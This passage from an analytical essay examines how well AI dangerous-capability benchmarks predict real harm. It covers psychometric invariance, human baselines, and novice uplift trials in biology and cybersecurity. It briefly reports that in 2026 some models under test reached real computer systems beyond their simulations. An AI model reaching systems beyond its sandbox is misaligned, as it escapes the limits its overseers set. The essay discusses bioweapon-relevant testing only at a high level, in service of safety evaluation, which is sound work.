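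But the link between token counts and human effort is fragile. Hu and Wang cite an experiment on models trained to imitate the written reasoning of other models. The imitators still wrote long chains of thought, but their token counts had an average correlation with human times of only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. Two models could therefore answer a test equally well while their token counts led to quite different estimates of its difficulty.

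A higher effort setting may not make a model think much longer. Hu and Wang ran both of their models on low, medium and high effort, and found that the average number of tokens barely changed on arithmetic. They conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit on the length of the chain of thought. An evaluator who found equal scores at low and high effort on a biology test might conclude that the test measures recall, even though the model had done nearly the same amount of thinking both times. Evaluators should therefore report the number of tokens the model wrote as well as the setting.

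### Supplying the facts

Evaluators could separate the two benefits of thinking by making the test open-book as well. They would run each item four times, with and without a chain of thought and with and without a sheet of the necessary facts. Here are imaginary results for two tests:

| Test | At once, no sheet | Thinking, no sheet | At once, with sheet | Thinking, with sheet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
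| Obscure facts | 50% | 65% | 90% | 91% |
| Multi-step problems | 50% | 65% | 58% | 82% |

Without the sheet, thinking adds 15 points to both scores, so the usual experiment couldn't distinguish the tests. With the sheet, thinking adds only one point on the obscure facts, which suggests that thinking had been helping the model remember them. On the multi-step problems, it adds 24 points, because the model still has to combine the facts on the sheet.

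A fifth run that replaced the chain of thought with filler would show how much of those 24 points came from extra computation alone. If filler helped as much as the chain of thought, the model would be combining the facts without writing the steps down.

Experts would have to prepare the sheets. For VCT, virologists would have to agree on which facts each question requires, and a sheet that included too much would give away the answer. Sheets for the most hazardous questions would also have to stay private, because they would collect facts that the test writers were careful to keep apart.

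## Why is it hard to profile a model with measures made for people?

Human-based profiling describes items or models with measures that come from people, such as experts' fact sheets, expert labels, human task times and human scores. It assumes that if people answer an item from recall, or find it hard or slow, a model will too. It also assumes that a score implies the same abilities in a model as in a person. Both assumptions may be wrong. For example, a fact sheet from virologists would list what a virologist needs to answer a question, but a model might need different facts, or it might have stored the whole answer and need none of them.

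A clock puzzle shows how both assumptions can fail. The hour and minute hands of a clock point the same way at noon. How long is it until they next do so? The minute hand makes a full turn each hour and the hour hand makes a twelfth of a turn, so the minute hand gains 11/12 of a turn per hour. It has to gain a whole turn to catch up, which takes 12/11 hours, or about 65 minutes and 27 seconds. An expert would label this item as reasoning, and many people would find it slow and hard. But the puzzle is common in puzzle books and job interviews, so a model has probably read the answer many times and may recall it easily.

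If the hour hand took ten hours to go round instead of twelve, a person who had worked out the first answer could use the same method again. The minute hand would gain 9/10 of a turn per hour and catch up after 66 minutes and 40 seconds. A model that only remembered the first answer couldn't solve this version, even though it earned the same mark as the person on the original puzzle. Only the person's mark was good evidence about the new one. Many current models could derive both answers, but getting the famous version right doesn't show that.

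### Equal scores that mean different things

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to people who differ in language or background. Before comparing the groups, they check for measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the ability it measures in the same way in each group. In symbols, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where X is the set of answers, ξ (xi) is the ability, g is the group and F is the probability distribution. If we know a test taker's ability, also knowing whether it is a model or a person should not help us predict its answers.

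There are also weaker forms of invariance. Suppose the score on item i is Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ, where ξ is the ability, λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on it, αᵢ is the item's starting level and εᵢ is noise. Configural invariance requires only that the same items belong together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal λᵢ, and scalar invariance requires equal αᵢ too. A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms for one group would still show how much each member had gained, but it couldn't show which group was heavier. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore treats comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until researchers have shown scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

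A single item can also break the rule if test takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. This is the differential item functioning mentioned earlier. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) uses a common check for it, which predicts right and wrong answers from both ability and group. If group still matters after accounting for ability, the item favours one group.

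Suppose that, among models and people with equal total scores, 90% of the models but 40% of the people answer a rare-fact item correctly. The models' odds of success are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the people's are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so the odds ratio is 13.5. If the item were equally hard for both groups, the ratio would be about 1. The natural logarithm of 13.5 is 2.6, so in item response theory (IRT), with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, the item is 2.6 units easier for models than for people.

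If the models do better on such items and the totals are equal, they must do worse elsewhere. Here is an imaginary test with ten rare-fact items and ten multi-step puzzles:

| Test taker | Rare facts | Puzzles | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical model | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Typical person | 4 | 9 | 13 |

A person with a total score of 13 could probably solve a new problem after looking up the facts, but a model with the same total might not. An evaluator who set a danger threshold at 13 because people with that score can solve such problems would be wrong to assume the same of the model.

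The evaluator can't tell from this calculation which items to distrust. Because the calculation matches test takers on total score, the puzzles appear to favour people by the same ratio of 13.5. If the evaluator matched them on the puzzles alone, the puzzles would look neutral and the rare facts would appear to favour models even more. Researchers usually avoid this problem by using anchor items that they trust to work equally well in both groups, but it is hard to know which items those would be for people and models.

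Matching people and models by score is also hard. On VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, leading models outscore nearly all the experts, so there are few people to match them with.

Differential functioning is common even when all the test takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the same items in English and other languages. On average, 31.8% of MMLU items and 48.3% of items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, differed significantly in difficulty between English and the other language. The mean shifts were 1.50 units for MMLU and 1.14 for MGSM, which change the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points across both tests. If difficulty changes this much in translation, we shouldn't assume that it is the same for people and models.

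### The case against human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that a psychological test is made for a particular population. They compare giving one to a model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero doesn't mean the robot is dead.

There are two separate objections to profiling a model with measures made for people. The first is population mismatch. Test designers choose and weight items using answers from a certain group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and a model doesn't belong to that group. The weights may be wrong for the model, so its score may not predict what the same score would predict for a person. The second objection, construct mismatch, would remain even if the weights fit. Psychologists derived traits such as extraversion from the behaviour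 of people, who have bodies and social lives. Describing how models differ from one another may require different traits.

Although VCT is not a psychological test of this kind, SecureBio also selected its items for being hard for people, rather than for models, by checking that non-experts couldn't find the answers online.

Sühr and colleagues also warn that a match between human and model scores can be almost meaningless. Personality questionnaires often include opposing statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. Researchers reverse the scores for the second kind before averaging. A model that gives the same answer to every statement therefore scores near the middle of the scale, as most people do.

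Evidence suggests that many models do something close to this. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item questionnaire about the "Big Five" personality traits. They measured average agreement with the two kinds of statement before reversing any scores. Test takers who agree more with one kind should agree less with the other if they differ mainly in the trait, but more with both if they differ mainly in how readily they choose high numbers.

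Depending on the trait, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to a habit of answering towards one end of the scale, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to every statement, but the models' correlations stayed positive without them. The habit was weaker in the ten proprietary models but didn't disappear.

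Even a test written specially for models can give consistent results without measuring what its name suggests. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things models actually do, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. The answers formed five consistent traits. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour, their ratings correlated only 0.09 on average with the models' self-descriptions. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters found it much more guarded.

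*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that human data often fail tests of invariance too, especially across populations, so a model's failure reveals little about the model. Models can also do better when they imitate particular people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), researchers gave models information about individuals and had them answer as those individuals would. Gemma 4 31B reached configural invariance, the weakest form, with the human answers under several conditions, while Qwen 3.5 Plus often needed some items removed first. However, imitating someone's answers doesn't reveal the model's own traits.

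All of this evidence is about traits, and it applies to ability tests only by analogy. A statement about worrying has no right answer, so a habit of agreeing can decide the whole score. On a biology test with four options per question, always choosing option C earns about 25%, so a model that scores 80% must be doing something else. To show that human ability tests mislead when given to models, researchers would need to compare how people and models do on the same questions.

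### Are the same questions hard for both?

Judging by competition mathematics, the difficulty of a problem for people only partly predicts its difficulty for models. *RIDE* (2025) compared models' average accuracy on each problem with a human difficulty rating from Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community. The rank correlation was −0.52, so models tended to do worse on the problems that people rated as harder. Squaring the correlation suggests that the human ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in how the problems rank by model accuracy. The ratings are opinions, though, and people's actual success rates might match the models' results better or worse.

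*Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with students' answers to the same questions about graphs of motion. ChatGPT was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on more of the questions than the students were. Some of that contrast would appear even if the model resembled a student, because running one model many times is like giving one student the same test many times, which produces more extreme results per question than testing a whole class. Sühr and colleagues list as an open problem whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population.

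Marking answers can also be hard for people and models for different reasons. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) studied models that grade pupils' short answers and found that agreement among human graders didn't reliably predict how well a model agreed with them. Human graders disagree because an answer or the marking guide is ambiguous, while models may have trouble with children's spelling or the way they split words into tokens. The paper warns against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty".

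None of these comparisons used hazardous questions, and they don't support a simple rule such as "models find human reasoning items easy". How hard people find an item partly predicts how hard models find it, but not well enough to label individual items.

The assumption about bundles of abilities has a similar problem. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But Sühr and colleagues point out that correlated scores may reflect a mixture of model size and the amount of training data, rather than a general ability like the one psychologists find in people.

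The number of factors also depends on which models researchers include. Zhou and colleagues on the ADeLe Team note that earlier studies found three factors, one factor and two, and they attribute the disagreement partly to changes in the models. If every model in a study can do long division, or none can, that ability explains none of the differences between them, so factor analysis won't find it. The method works better for people because human abilities are much more stable from one generation to the next.

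A model can have some of the traits that usually occur together in people without having the rest. A person who passes the bar exam is unlikely to invent court cases by accident. Models have also passed the exam, but Sühr and colleagues report that a Wyoming judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that AI had generated.

### Why evaluators still need people

A model's score on VCT means little unless we know that virologists scored much lower on questions in their own areas. That comparison doesn't require measurement invariance, because it only covers how many of these questions the model and the virologists answered correctly. We would need invariance to conclude that the model has a virologist's ability and will therefore succeed at other things virologists do. Sühr and colleagues similarly accept benchmarks for ranking models trained on the same data, but doubt that a model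 that outperforms people on one task will also do so on another.

The risk from a model also depends on what people can already do. The longer an expert would need to find a fact, the more a model helps by supplying it, but that time is a poor measure of whether the model recalled the fact or reasoned its way to it.

Some patterns of effort also match between people and models. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, had 1,854 people and six models choose which of two invented social-media posts more clearly broke a hate-speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51–306% more before deciding. Because Davidson controlled the difficulty in advance, this result is better evidence than a correlation between existing items. But it shows only that the same change made the choice harder for both, and models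 could respond to that change in a quite different way.

Having models play the part of people might save evaluators the expense of human baselines, but the results so far are discouraging. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people with models playing a range of characters on questions about computer and mobile-device skills. Among people aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86.3% gave the lowest answer to every computer question. None of the models' characters in that group did. If a simulated novice knows too much, evaluators would underestimate how much help a real novice needs.

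Simulated test takers may rank questions in roughly the right order but misjudge how difficult each one is. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a case in which the typical error in estimated difficulty was 1.90 units, on items that ranged only from −2 to 2. Guessing 0 for every item would give a typical error of about 1.15 if the difficulties were evenly spread.

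### Rating what a task demands

Evaluators can ask what an item requires instead of how hard it was for a group of test takers. Zhou and colleagues did this with the 18 demand scales described earlier, in a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. Their method, ADeLe, scores each model separately, so it avoids the problem that an unstable population causes for factor analysis and ordinary IRT.

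The ADeLe scales also reveal mismatches between the abilities benchmarks are meant to test and those they require. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities the designers said they were measuring with those the scales detected. SciBench, a set of university science problems, had the best match, with 40% of the abilities on either list appearing on both. ChemLLMBench, a chemistry test, had 25%, and nine of the benchmarks had no overlap.

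The levels are still based on people, however. Zhou and colleagues began with knowledge, where the levels roughly follow stages of education from primary school to graduate study. They noticed that about one person in 10^(l − 1) could answer a question at level l, and extended this rule of thumb to the other scales. About one person in 100 could solve a level-3 item, and about one in 1,000 could solve a level-4 item. The Volume scale follows the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need.

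These levels are judgements, not measured success rates. Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 items, with three raters per item, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. Before the meeting, their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would give. On a six-level scale, that corresponds to a typical spread of roughly 0.7 of a level. Each level represents a tenfold change in how many people could solve an item, so the raters' estimates of that number could easily differ by a factor of five. According to the paper, some raters lacked the knowledge to judge difficult items, and tiredness may have affected others.

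GPT-4o then rated the full set. Its match with the human consensus, given earlier as a correlation of 0.86, appears in one of the paper's tables as the same agreement index. Using a model as the rater adds another risk, because models are poor judges of what people find hard. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of reading and writing questions. Averaging several models' ratings might not help much, because in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates agreed more closely with one another than with the difficulties students experienced. Neither study gave models ADeLe's detailed instructions and examples, which may reduce the error.

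Zhou and colleagues don't treat human ratings as the gold standard. They argue that the scales should also be judged by how well they predict which items a model will get right, a test that human opinion can't settle. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which seems too high. The ADeLe Team's own chart gives 0.882 and 0.870 for those two models, but those figures are for new questions from familiar tasks. They are also success rates on pairs of questions, the measure described earlier, rather than the share of predictions that were right. For unfamiliar tasks, the rates were 0.851 and 0.843.

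We can't tell from good predictions whether a model reasoned. Raters might score the clock puzzle fairly high on logical reasoning but low on Atypicality, the scale for how unlikely an item is to have appeared elsewhere. The team's reasoning score excludes only items that demand more of something else than of reasoning, so it would include the clock puzzle, and a model that had memorized the answer would get credit for reasoning. An evaluator could avoid this by recalculating the score from unfamiliar items only.

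Evaluators can measure some demands without human ratings, as *MolecularIQ* did with the complexity of molecules. A developer could similarly count how often the training text states the answer to an item. For the clock puzzle, that count would be a better guide to familiarity than anyone's opinion. Sühr and colleagues see control over questions and training as an advantage that psychologists lack. An evaluator can change one feature of a question and give it to the same model again, or train several models on the same material before comparing them. People would still have to decide which features to change and what to count.

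## Do high scores predict real help to a person or a real attack?

A benchmark can measure exactly what it claims to and still be a poor guide to what happens when someone uses the model. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome outside the test. A driving theory test has it if people with higher marks later have fewer accidents. For a dangerous-capability benchmark, the outcome is usually whether a person succeeds at something they could not have done with a search engine. To measure predictive validity directly, evaluators would have to score several models, measure how much each one helps people, and check whether the higher-scoring models help more.

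Medicine provides a harmless example of high scores that didn't predict real help to people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found that models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this failure. The models had the knowledge, but users often didn't get it from them or didn't act on it.

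### What stops people now?

How much a high score should worry us depends on what currently prevents people from causing harm. One view is that the necessary facts are so scattered that a model's recall of them is dangerous by itself. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio sees a stark difference between typing a question to get a synthesised answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success. He disagrees with early sceptics, who argued that language models only repeat what anyone can find with a search engine. If he is right, a test of recall such as WMDP measures a hazardous ability even in a model that can't solve a new problem.

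Others think that facts are easy enough to find, and that help with planning the work and fixing it when it fails is scarcer. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* calls troubleshooting a delicate experiment an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. On this view, VCT is much more relevant than WMDP. Epoch AI agrees, and compares many WMDP questions to a science quiz. Epoch AI also doubts ProtocolQA, the LAB-Bench section on faulty procedures, because the test writers added the errors to published procedures, so an attacker could look up the correct version.

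A third view is that a model's knowledge matters little if an attacker lacks hands-on skill, equipment and materials. Epoch AI cites virologists who point out that a well-equipped laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A written test of a model cannot show whether an attacker could overcome these obstacles.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute the claim that manual skill is a barrier. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose an undocumented fault takes years. They also cite iGEM, a competition in which 7,500 students a year engineer biological systems. These students usually have teachers and a laboratory, so iGEM is better evidence that people can learn the skills than that they can learn them alone. Jia and colleagues accept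 that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest path to misuse doesn't require it.

These views predict different results. If scattered facts are the main obstacle, models should help most when people would otherwise have to search for them, and much less once everyone has the key document. If planning and troubleshooting are the obstacle, good advice should help people get past the points where others get stuck. If hands-on skill is the obstacle, people with models should do better on written tasks but no better in laboratory work.

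### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including VCT, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only web search. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most of them attempted one longer task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

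Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy was about 5% with only the web and over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. They report the difference as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the interval is for an odds ratio. The gain is large, but the novices with models still got about four answers in five wrong.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On VCT they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. Experts scored higher on the fourth test, which covered common molecular-biology methods, by 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models or ask colleagues, so the results don't show that a novice with a model could replace an expert in a laboratory.

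The models often did better without the novices. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using models scored 42.2%. Many participants didn't know when to trust the models, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found the full questions online, so the extra points may not have come from people and models working well together.

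One task provides some evidence that models help by gathering facts. In a long virology exercise, every participant received the main published paper, and those with models did no better than those without (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper meant participants had to read for information rather than search for it. The comparison is weak, because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section and models refused some requests.

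The study also found signs of help with troubleshooting. Access to models raised the share of responses that corrected a major error by 37 percentage points. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the interval runs from 6 to 67 points and language models counted these responses.

But the outcome in this study was also a benchmark score. The results show that a person using a model gains some of its ability on these tests. They can't show whether the person would do better in a laboratory, which Zhang and colleagues call an urgent open question. SecureBio, which built several of the tests, also co-wrote the study.

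### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to answer that question with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the web alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests.

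Participants were told the goal of each task but had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models and five without them did. The table compares these results with the team's planning assumptions and with the forecasts of specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

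| Completed the core tasks | Web only | Web and models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

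The result is much harder to reconcile with an effect as large as the one at the computer. If people with models had 4.16 times the web-only group's odds of success, about 23% of them, or 17 of 77, would have succeeded. Four did.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. This analysis suggests that models increase success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest loss to more than a doubling. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the web-only group.

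### Why both results can be right

The two studies used many of the same models, so better models alone can't explain the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both, suggests as an explanation that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

Part of the reason is that experts write benchmark questions in technical terms and leave out what doesn't matter, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the reply makes sense. For example, someone who calls a collapsed loaf "flat" may get advice about yeast when the dough had risen for too long. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video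 than from a description.

The main outcome also required success on every core task, so help with growing cells can't raise the number of people who finish if most of them get stuck on another task. Many got stuck on joining pieces of DNA, which begins with choosing which pieces to join and how, a problem that people can solve entirely on a computer.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see where people with models had failed at this task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the correct materials, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Because only 12 finished the task, the original count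 had made hands-on skill look like the main barrier.

The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so others might have done worse even with the right plan. And 17 of the 29 still failed, so hands-on skill or luck probably mattered too. But Joe Torres, an author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

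This weakens the trial as evidence that a lack of hands-on skill is what limits harm. At least on this task, many people failed because they had a bad plan, which fits the view that help with planning and troubleshooting is what's scarce. The trial didn't test whether access to materials limits harm, because both groups worked in a stocked laboratory.

A similar task in the computer study had a very different result. Zhang and colleagues asked novices to design pieces of DNA in ABC-Bench, and those with models scored 77.8%, compared with 16.7% for those without. But those novices could program, and the benchmark gave them a precise problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models did much worse on poorly written requests. A high score on a well-written question can therefore overestimate how much the model helps someone who doesn't know what to ask.

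Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. A new trial could find a larger benefit, but we can't infer from better advice on one planning step how many more people would finish the whole sequence. Active Site, which ran the trial, treats the result in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later comparisons.

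*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Developers had to decide on safeguards before either study existed. In June 2025, Epoch AI examined eight AI companies' biological-risk tests and found no strong evidence in them that models could enable amateurs to develop weapons. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers a low benchmark score reassuring but a high one ambiguous, because benchmarks nearly always leave out real-world complications.

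The other tests were hard to assess because companies published so little about them. Anthropic, for example, had set a threshold of a fivefold improvement in a trial where people with only the internet scored 25%. Meeting it would take a score of 125%, and Anthropic hadn't explained whether scores could exceed 100%. As far as Epoch AI knew, four of the eight companies had published nothing about whether they had tested for biological risk.

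Epoch AI still thought that Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof of danger. The disagreement is about the burden of proof. Suppose a company's threshold is a doubling of success on a typical laboratory task. The trial's estimate was 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may or may not have reached that threshold. A company that requires proof of danger would leave its safeguards unchanged, while one that acts unless it can rule out the danger would strengthen them.

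Part of the case for precaution is that trials and safeguards both take time. In lessons from the laboratory trial published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He estimates that recent classifiers for blocking hazardous requests took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for a trial to demonstrate danger could lack working safeguards when it needed them.

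Precaution has drawbacks too, because safeguards also block legitimate scientific questions. And if no test can rule out danger, a rule that assumes a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise gives little guidance, because every capable model would need the strictest safeguards, whatever its score.

METR's author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks are still a useful guide in the months between trials. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and he estimates that VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Adding another model is fairly easy once a trial has recruited its participants, so researchers could test predictive validity by assigning different models to different groups. The 2025 trial let people switch freely between models, so it can't show whether higher-scoring models helped more. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten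 its safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model's weights.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either an early version of Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Plans written with Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average and those written with Beam scored 0.4. The trial tests whether Beam adds to the help already available from another model, not whether it helps more than a web search. Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant and that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's own laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage.

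### When the task is the attack

In cybersecurity, a model with the right tools can carry out an attack itself, so a test can come much closer to the outcome it is meant to predict. In 2026, AISI used a simulated 32-step network attack, which tests whether a model can combine skills that ordinary hacking challenges test separately. If one failure ended the attempt, a model that completed each step 95% of the time would finish all 32 steps only about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time.

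A small improvement on short tasks can therefore produce a large improvement on a complete attack. The calculation is only illustrative because a real agent can often retry a step, and some steps are much harder than others.

A simulation also predicts a real attack only as well as it resembles a real network, where staff may notice an intruder and shut down access. But in several cases in 2026, models under test reached real computer systems, so their abilities were not limited to simulations.

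A person directing a model might accomplish less than the model can alone, as happened in the biology and medical studies. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for AISI in which 157 people with different levels of skill attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half with AI tools and half without. Unlike AISI's simulated attack, the trial can separate the help a model gives to less skilled attackers from what the model can do by itself.

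### Little evidence on chemistry

There is much less evidence of this kind for chemistry. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of how much models help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Most of the trials it lists are about biology. A 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts covered a mix of these threats and found no significant benefit, but its combined result can't show whether models help with chemical threats alone.

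The biology results may not carry over to chemistry, because the practical obstacles are different. If a new model scores ten points higher on WMDP's chemistry questions, evaluators have little basis for estimating how many more people could overcome those obstacles with its help.
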